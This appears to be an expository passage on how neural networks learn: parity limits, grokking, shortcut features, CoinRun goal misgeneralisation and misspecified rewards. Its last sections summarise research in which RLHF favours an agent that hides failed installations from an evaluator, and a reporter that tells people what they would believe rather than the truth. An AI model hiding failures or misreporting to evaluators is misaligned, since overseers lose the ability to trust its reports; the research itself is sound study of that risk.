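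Numerical precision determines how much averaging is too much. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, limit each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ. They prove two thresholds for the batch size b, the number of examples averaged in each step:

- If b is less than 1/(8ρ), stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.
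- If b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², it can do no more than an algorithm that receives only approximate averages over the data. Such an algorithm needs exponentially many averages, or exponentially precise ones, to learn parity.

With ρ = 0.001, the first threshold is 125 examples and the second is well over a million. Both results are unconditional. The first result also holds for full gradient descent on a fixed training set, if ρ is small enough relative to the number of examples.

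These theorems give limited support to Sutskever's claim that success is only a matter of data and training. They show that a network can learn parity if someone builds a suitable learning algorithm into its starting weights, but engineers normally start from random weights. For random starting weights, Abbe and Sandon prove that full gradient descent with added noise fails on a typical hidden subset. They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent also fails, even without added noise.

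Other rules may be out of reach for every fast learning algorithm. A good cipher with a fixed secret key produces an output that depends only on its input, but someone without the key should not be able to predict the output from examples. Cryptography assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Abbe and colleagues note that this kind of hardness depends on the same assumption.

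### Hidden progress on small subsets

Parity becomes learnable by ordinary training if it depends on only a few bits. There are 2^50 subsets of 50 bits, but only 19,600 of them contain exactly three bits. If the learner has to identify one of those, the bound on the variance becomes G²/19,600. The typical difference between gradients can then be as large as G/140, which is large enough for training to use.

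Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested subsets of two to four positions among 10, 20 or 30 bits. They tried 15 network configurations and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of bits, d, with an exponent that increased with the number of hidden positions, k. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable for methods that use only noisy averages, and the proof relies on no unproven assumptions.

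In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. None of a million trials succeeded very early, as some would have by luck if training had been searching at random for the right subset. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and little on the random choice of examples.

Barak and colleagues explain the delay with a simple case. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the k hidden bits. A single unit adds up all the bits and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The gradient for bit i depends on the average of the label times bit i, over inputs where the total is positive. Multiplying the label by bit i leaves a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is in the hidden subset, because the bit cancels out, and a product of k + 1 bits if it isn't. The total is positive when most of the bits are +1, and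 this majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. The weights for the hidden positions therefore receive slightly larger gradients from the start.

The difference is small, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows in proportion to d^(k−1), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of bits and k is the number of hidden positions. With four hidden positions, doubling the number of bits means about eight times as many examples are needed.

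Throughout the plateau, the error barely moved, but the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing. Barak and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network and at least three hidden positions, the error is at least 49% for almost all the training time before success. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) extends this line of work with a measure called effective width, which links what a network can represent during training to the information in its gradients.

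A flat error curve is therefore weak evidence that training has failed. It also doesn't indicate that training will eventually succeed, because the curve would be flat too if the hidden subset were too large to learn.

### Grokking

In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues drew new examples for every step, so the networks could not memorise them. When they reused a small set of examples, the networks showed grokking, the delayed improvement described earlier.

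Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on half of all the division problems modulo 97, where answers are remainders after division by 97. They represented each number as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to work out the arithmetic from the examples. Its accuracy on the training problems was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect.

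Smaller training sets led to longer delays. Another task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, and the network trained on about 25–30% of all the problems. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to success by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make success take five to eight times as long.

Some tasks showed no late improvement. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not learn the rule within the 100,000-step limit, even with 95% of the problems in the training set. The two numbers in each problem determine the answer, so missing information cannot explain the failure. A longer run might have succeeded.

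The delay depends heavily on how the network is set up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute grokking to the size of the weights, because a network can fit its training examples with a wide range of large weights but does well on new cases only in a narrower range. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu and colleagues found that their formulas for the delay in linear regression also matched its behaviour in nonlinear networks.

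Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, often shortens the delay, but grokking does not require it. Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) calculates the delay without weight decay in a simple statistical model. Even when the model has almost learned the useful part of the rule, leftover effects of fitting irrelevant features can delay or prevent good performance on new cases. Grokking still has no single accepted explanation, according to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026).

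### Labels for intermediate steps

Parity on a large subset becomes much easier to learn if the training data include partial results. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, split the hidden positions into pairs and labelled each pair with its parity. They combined the pairs into groups of four, eight and so on, labelling each group the same way, until one label covered the whole subset. The network learned to produce these labels in order before giving the final answer.

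The gradient bound helps explain why this works. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million subsets of 16 positions but only 496 pairs. The bound limits the typical difference between gradients to about G/24,500 for the final label alone, compared with G/22 for the first intermediate label.

Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network trained this way learns parity with a polynomial number of examples and steps. They also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned 32-bit parity easily with the intermediate labels, but learned nothing in more than two million steps without them. They cite a similar difference in eight-digit addition, where training on intermediate calculations raised accuracy from about 35% to over 99%.

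The approach extends well beyond parity. Any rule that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, and Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn the rule efficiently if the training data include the output of every gate. They also state that some of these rules cannot be learned by any polynomial-time method without those outputs. Unlike the first result, this claim depends on unproved assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory.

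Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient step when it is trained with labels for the intermediate steps. The proof uses teacher forcing, where the network receives the correct results of earlier steps during training instead of its own. Their network has a built-in function that computes the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

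In experiments with 32 hidden positions among 64 bits, training on the final answer alone made no progress. Intermediate labels without teacher forcing improved the early steps, but errors accumulated, so the final answer never got better than chance. Teacher forcing solved the task, as did a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced informative results.

All these methods add information to the training data. The label for a pair helps identify two of the hidden positions, and only someone who knew the subset could have written it. Intermediate labels let training find the rule, even though the input at test time is no more informative than before.

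### What is hard for a transformer with a fixed number of layers?

A transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation before each output, however long its input is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove, without relying on unproven conjectures, that this restricts a transformer to problems in a class called uniform TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a threshold.

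Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that such a transformer cannot solve exactly on all long inputs, including systems of linear equations. These results are conditional, and the one for linear equations assumes that some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside uniform TC⁰. The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might solve every case that arises in practice.

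A threshold circuit of fixed depth can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, so depth does not explain the trouble with parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers another explanation, studying parity on all the bits so that there is no hidden subset to find. Recurrent networks learn this rule easily and apply it correctly to longer inputs, but transformers have persistent difficulty with it.

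Their explanation uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, it is n for parity, roughly √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a rule that copies the first bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer's output is highly sensitive to its input bits, it is also easily altered by small changes to the parameters. If a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its parameters produces an average squared change in output of at least close to 1 on long inputs. Replacing every output of +1 or −1 with 0 would produce a change of 1.

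Parameter settings that compute parity on long inputs are therefore surrounded by much worse ones. The theorem is unconditional, but it does not prove that gradient descent can never reach one that computes parity. Hahn and Rofin argue that the theorem explains why training rarely finds one.

Neither theorem applies to a transformer that can write down intermediate results and read them back. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude that case from their model. Hahn and Rofin find that the brittleness disappears when the transformer has a scratchpad, where it can record the parity of the bits so far and update it one bit at a time.

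## When several rules fit the training data, which one does the network learn?

A network usually learns the rule that gradient descent reaches most easily, which may not be the one its designers intended. If several rules give the same answers on nearly all the training examples, the network's score does not show which one it learned, and the difference appears only on inputs where the rules disagree. In these cases, unlike with parity on many hidden bits, training can often produce the intended rule, and a small change to the data can be enough to do it.

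### Rules that agree in training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that score about equally well on held-out examples. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions satisfy the equations. The network's design, the optimisation method and the random starting weights all help determine which network training returns.

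In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or position, and all three rules would give the same answers on a held-out test with the same layout. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

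Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, because it does well on new examples from the training distribution but fails under other conditions. A shortcut need not be the rule that a person would find simplest, since the position rule has the structure of XOR. The shortcut also depends on the network. A convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same filters all over the image.

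Sometimes using the unwanted feature improves the best possible score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case the best rule for the training distribution would use the ink. When the intended features determine the answer, the intended rule already has the lowest possible error, but training may still return a different rule.

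### A worked example

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and half the pictures show cows and half show camels. The animal's shape always determines the label, so each picture contains enough information to classify it correctly. The background also matches the label in 95% of pictures, with cows on grass and camels on sand.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same mix | Backgrounds at random | Association reversed |
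|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Background, with the exceptions memorised | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% |

A network that identifies animals by the background is wrong on 95% of pictures when the association between animal and background is reversed, although the animal's shape is as visible as before.

An average score of 95% also doesn't show where the errors fall. Researchers often sort the test pictures into groups, here by animal and background, and report the accuracy on the worst group. The background rule misclassifies every picture of a cow on sand, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

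When shape and background agree in 95% of the training pictures, the shape rule fits better, because the background rule gets 500 of every 10,000 wrong. But a large network can bring its training loss just as low by using the background rule and memorising the exceptions. If the agreement were 100%, the two rules would give the same answer for every training and held-out picture.

### Why gradient descent often prefers the easier feature

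*Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the fraction of examples in which the feature matches the label, so it is 1 for shape and 0.95 for background. Availability is how easily a network learns to use the feature. The paper varies availability by using parity rules of different lengths, since rules that involve more bits are harder to learn.

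Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset with 50 features in which the simplest feature was also the least predictive. Using that feature took only one threshold, but it was uninformative in 10% of examples, so the best rule based on it alone would score 95%. Each of the other 49 features determined the answer perfectly, but its values alternated between the two classes in seven bands, so using it took six thresholds.

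The trained networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on held-out examples. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of the simple feature among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were not using the 49 perfectly predictive features. When they removed the simple feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100%. The networks could therefore learn the better rule from that many examples. With the simple feature present, they did not learn it at any of the learning rates, batch sizes, momentum values and weight decay values tried.

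Training accuracy was at least 98.4%, which suggests that the networks memorised most of the cases that the simple feature got wrong, as in the third rule in the table of cows and camels. The failure also occurs without distribution shift.

Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. They also prove a version of it for a network with one hidden layer and two perfectly predictive features. The simpler feature needs one threshold, and the other needs two. After training, the weights on the simpler feature are larger than those on the other by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

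The same pattern appears with images. Each picture in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half is enough to determine the label. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs among the pictures did not change their answers, even though one of the classifiers reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

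One explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Once a network answers most examples correctly using one feature, those examples contribute little to the gradient, so training does little to make it learn another.

The cows and camels show the size of the effect. Let m be the network's confidence in the right answer, which is zero when it is undecided and negative when it favours the wrong answer. The usual loss for yes-or-no questions is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength with which an example pushes m upwards is

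push = 1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start m is zero, so every picture pushes with a strength of 0.5. Suppose the network then learns to use the background as confidently as the data justify. For ordinary pictures, m is now ln 19, or about 2.9, and the push is 0.05. For the exceptions, m is about −2.9 and the push is 0.95. Relying more on shape would help with every picture, so the average push towards shape is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Learning the background has reduced this push by 81% from its original 0.5. With 99% agreement the reduction would be 96%, and with perfect agreement the push would shrink towards zero as the network grew more confident.

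In this calculation, some push towards shape remains as long as there are exceptions, so the network could eventually learn shape. But the push also shrinks if the network memorises the exceptions.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the effect with two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a vertical line just fitted between the crescents. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. This did not change with longer training, weight decay, a different optimisation method or a different architecture.

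Penalising large outputs instead of large weights did work. This limits the network's confidence, so examples it already gets right continue to contribute to the gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues also prove, for an idealised network, that strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to a weaker feature coupled to it.

Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature easy to learn. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn average differences between classes, then relationships between pairs of inputs, and only later more complex patterns. Language models likewise learn early to predict a word from the one before it. But the paper suggests that networks may really prefer patterns that are especially common in the training data, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature or in the data people collect.

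### How much data does it take to change the rule?

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a network will switch from one feature to another. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state the rule, which is fixed, plus the number needed to correct the rule's mistakes, which grows with the number of examples.

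In the example with 95% agreement, someone who knows a picture's background needs another 0.286 bits, on average, to specify its label, while someone who knows the shape needs none. If the shape rule takes, say, 10,000 bits more to state than the background rule, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 / 0.286, or about 35,000, pictures. With 99% agreement, the shape rule saves only 0.081 bits per picture, so it needs about 124,000 pictures to make up the difference. With perfect agreement, it saves nothing, so the background rule gives the shorter description however many pictures there are.

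Marty and colleagues used handwritten digits to test which rule a network learns. The network had to decide whether a digit was above or below 5, and the digit's colour offered an easier but less reliable clue. They estimated each rule's difficulty from the number of examples a network needed to learn it. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit's shape when it was larger. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed training set sizes at which networks switched rules had a correlation of 0.976.

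More data did not always help. In other experiments, the digit's shape did not fully determine the label, but a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image could settle it. There were many such patterns to learn, so networks with moderate amounts of data relied on shape. With more data they switched to the edge patterns, which would be useless in a setting with unfamiliar patterns. This second switch can happen only when the intended feature predicts the label imperfectly. In the cow and camel example, shape predicts the label perfectly, so more varied pictures can only favour shape.

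### Networks that differ only in their random seed

When several rules fit the training data, chance may determine which one a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They scored almost the same on held-out photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

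The researchers then tested the networks on altered photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, the average score was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large as on unaltered photographs. A network's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two networks gave different answers for 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

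D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more between the networks on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 pictures came from the unfamiliar camera, but sampling error would not easily explain the difference.

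The networks fail in different ways, so the new conditions alone cannot explain the failures. Some networks learned rules that work better under those conditions, but the held-out score could not be used to tell which networks these were.

Later work on language models suggests that scale can reduce this kind of variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first grew more alike and then diverged. Later in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones. Two models can agree because they have learned the same shortcut, so agreement is not evidence that they have learned the intended rule.

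### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced as a test for game-playing agents. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Software generates the levels, so the supply is almost unlimited.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game, where the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent received the screen pixels as input and learned to finish the levels reliably. The researchers then put the coin at random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

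The reward was correct and the coin was visible, but in training "go to the coin" and "go to the right" always led to the same place, so the reward could not distinguish between the two rules. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure after training for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right, so neither a short run nor a lack of levels explains it.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or runs into a monster.

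In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to collect coins anywhere in a level when their training varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level.

Other tasks needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

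In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered.

Besides "go to the right", a network could also learn to use the end wall as a substitute for the coin. The training method used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward the agent could still expect. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had evidently learned to associate the wall with reward, while the agent had learned to move right.

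*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves when ordinary training allows this. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that ignores the coin then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it may return such an agent.

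They propose instead to keep choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that ignores the coin, those are the levels where the coin has moved. They prove that an agent whose largest shortfall is within 0.01 of the smallest achievable is also within 0.01 of the best average score for any mix of the available levels. In experiments, training methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, but they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The method requires a simulator that can generate these levels and a reward that is correct in them.

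### Does the network lose the information or leave it unused?

A network that relies on the background might have discarded the animal's shape, or it might still compute the shape but give it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished these cases by retraining only the last layer of a classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. They trained a network in the usual way, froze the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer to a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group, so that the background no longer predicted the label.

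The experiments used four datasets with misleading associations. Waterbirds consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and only 1% of the pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" tend to appear with contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to tell whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of certain groups of people are a misleading clue.

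| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

So the network already contained most of the information about birds and hair that it had seemed to lack. The average fell because the misleading feature helps on the training mix.

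A second test supports this for the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but the same network reached 94% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them to recognise birds. To check, the researchers trained networks from scratch on pictures that joined a simple digit to a harder image. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the pictures, a new last layer could use the harder image almost as well as a network trained on that image alone. When the digit always agreed with the label, this still worked if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or truck. *From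 the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports more success with the cars and trucks, using a spectral analysis of training to pick out a network's most important features.

Retraining the last layer on balanced examples adds evidence that the original data largely lacked about which feature to trust, so it doesn't show that more training is enough. Someone also has to know which feature is misleading in order to balance the examples.

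### Have scale, pretraining and varied data reduced the problem?

Most of these experiments used small networks or classifiers trained for one task. Many later systems start from models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. According to Marty and colleagues' theory, this should help, because a network that can already recognise animals needs less data to learn a rule based on their shape.

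But pretraining introduces its own associations. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, can classify a picture without further training by choosing the caption that fits it best. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested one version on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset, so it could not have learned the dataset's link between birds and backgrounds. It scored 75.3% on average but only 47.2% on the worst group. CLIP also tends to detect trains wherever there are railway tracks, which *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) links to how often the two appear together in CLIP's training data.

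The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Its hardest test, UrbanCars, shows city and country cars with two misleading clues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives the rank correlation of accuracy with model size and with training set size, where 1 would mean that larger always did better and 0 would mean no relationship.

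| Test | Number of parameters | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On the worst group in UrbanCars, it was 4.2 points worse on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Greater size therefore didn't reliably improve results on the worst group, though the evidence that it harms them is weak.

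The choice of training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different kinds of model. Among models of the same type, those trained on larger and better-filtered datasets also tended to do better.

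Other evidence is more favorable to larger models. *From What to How* (2025) finds that larger versions of CLIP are consistently better at telling real members of a category from misleading look-alikes. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain some of the errors attributed to them in an earlier benchmark. The results may therefore depend on how many misleading clues a test combines and how well it isolates them.

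Models that give written answers to questions about images have the problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading associations from real images and tested 15 large models. Even the best models of the time frequently relied on these associations.

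## What if training rewards something other than the correct response?

When training rewards something other than the correct response, more training makes the network better at earning the reward, but its responses may stay wrong or get worse, even if the input contains everything the network needs. One important cause is an evaluator who has less information than the network and rewards responses that only look correct. Better evaluation can help, and the clearest evidence comes from tasks where a computer can check the answer.

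### Wrong signals and ambiguous signals

A training signal is ambiguous if an incorrect rule earns as much reward as the correct one. In CoinRun, for example, running to the end of the level earned the same reward as going to the coin. More varied training situations can remove this ambiguity. A signal is wrong if an incorrect rule earns more reward than the correct one. Adding situations won't fix a wrong signal if the same evaluator grades them the same way.

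Suppose an evaluator mislabels 4% of cases and always makes the same mistake in the same situation. If the input determines the evaluator's labels, a universally consistent training method will bring the network's disagreement with those labels close to zero. The network's error rate against the correct answers will therefore approach 4%. A held-out test labeled by the same evaluator would show almost no errors.

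Random labeling mistakes do less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern the network can learn. If every case has a 4% chance of a wrong label, whatever its content, the most common label for each input is still the correct one, and with enough data the network learns to give it.

### An evaluator with less information than the network

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and training favours the kind of response they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of what the network does.

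In their model, the policy observes the full state of its environment, so it has all the information it needs. Let s be a sequence of states and G(s) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only some observations O(s), such as a log file, and has to guess which sequence produced them. The apparent value of the sequence is

G_obs(s) = E[G(s′) | O(s)]

Here E is an average over the sequences s′ that could have produced the observations, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. The evaluator prefers sequence a to sequence b with probability

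1 / (1 + e^(−β·(G_obs(a) − G_obs(b))))

where β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the option that seems better. If the observations reveal the whole state, G_obs equals G, and enough comparisons determine the best policy. If they don't, standard RLHF still treats the comparisons as if they were based on G. It then selects the policy with the highest apparent value, and this remains true with unlimited data.

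One of their examples is an agent that has to install a driver and then a second program, while the evaluator reads only the log. The driver is worth 1 point and the program another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The program installs successfully half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Such a log therefore appears to be worth −2.

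| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try both, report any failure | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try both, hide any failure | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Install only the driver | 1 | −2 |

Training selects the policy that hides failures, although the policy that reports them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates the selected policy's value by more than the best policy's, so the selected policy looks better. The definition concerns only the policy's effects, so it applies whether or not the network intends to deceive anyone.

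A more suspicious evaluator would remove this incentive. In the example, the evaluator would have to think that a log with only the driver has more than a five in six chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion can also make training select a worse policy. Suppose the program installs successfully only 10% of the time, so that the best policy is to stop after the driver, for 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure will value it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying the program and reporting any failure is worth −2.5 on average, both in truth and to the evaluator, so training selects that instead.

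This is overjustification, in which a policy gives up true value and the evaluator underestimates it by less. Lang and colleagues consider the case where the state determines what the evaluator sees. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy is not among those RLHF would select, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

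They also trained agents on the installation task with simulated evaluators, and the agents switched between policies where the theory predicted. The theory assumes that evaluators weigh expected values consistently, which real people do not. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

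An evaluator who lacks information could ask the network for it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a network to answer such questions honestly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, could produce a perfect video. To predict that video accurately, the system must somehow represent the replacement or the tampering, so it has information that people lack.

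Engineers could add a part called the reporter, which uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases, where people are confident of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases people can't judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two rules the reporter might learn. A *direct translator* puts the network's picture of events into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

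The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers wherever people are right. If the training set contains 1,000 questions with correct labels, both score 1,000, so the scores favour neither. If people were fooled on five of the questions and labelled them wrongly, the human simulator still scores 1,000 but the direct translator scores only 995, so the scores favour the human simulator. Removing those five questions would only restore the tie. To favour the direct translator, the training set would need correct labels for cases that fool people, and these are the hardest labels to obtain.

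Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would favour the direct translator anyway, because the network has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, and they could not rule out the human simulator. Their argument shows that the failure is possible but does not show how often it would occur. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

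*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studies language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal values, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one, especially in the middle layers. Rewarding wrong answers apparently doesn't always remove the right ones from the network.

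### How much do networks know that their answers leave out?

Several studies report that, in models nobody deliberately trained to make errors, probes identify the correct answer far more often than the models give it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In each model, a probe identified the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The gap did not close as model size increased from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

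A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. To check for this, Ding and Zhang edited one model's internal values to remove the signal that the probe used. The difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reversed counterpart shrank by 96%, so the model did use the signal. But adjusting only the signal did not reliably change the final answers.

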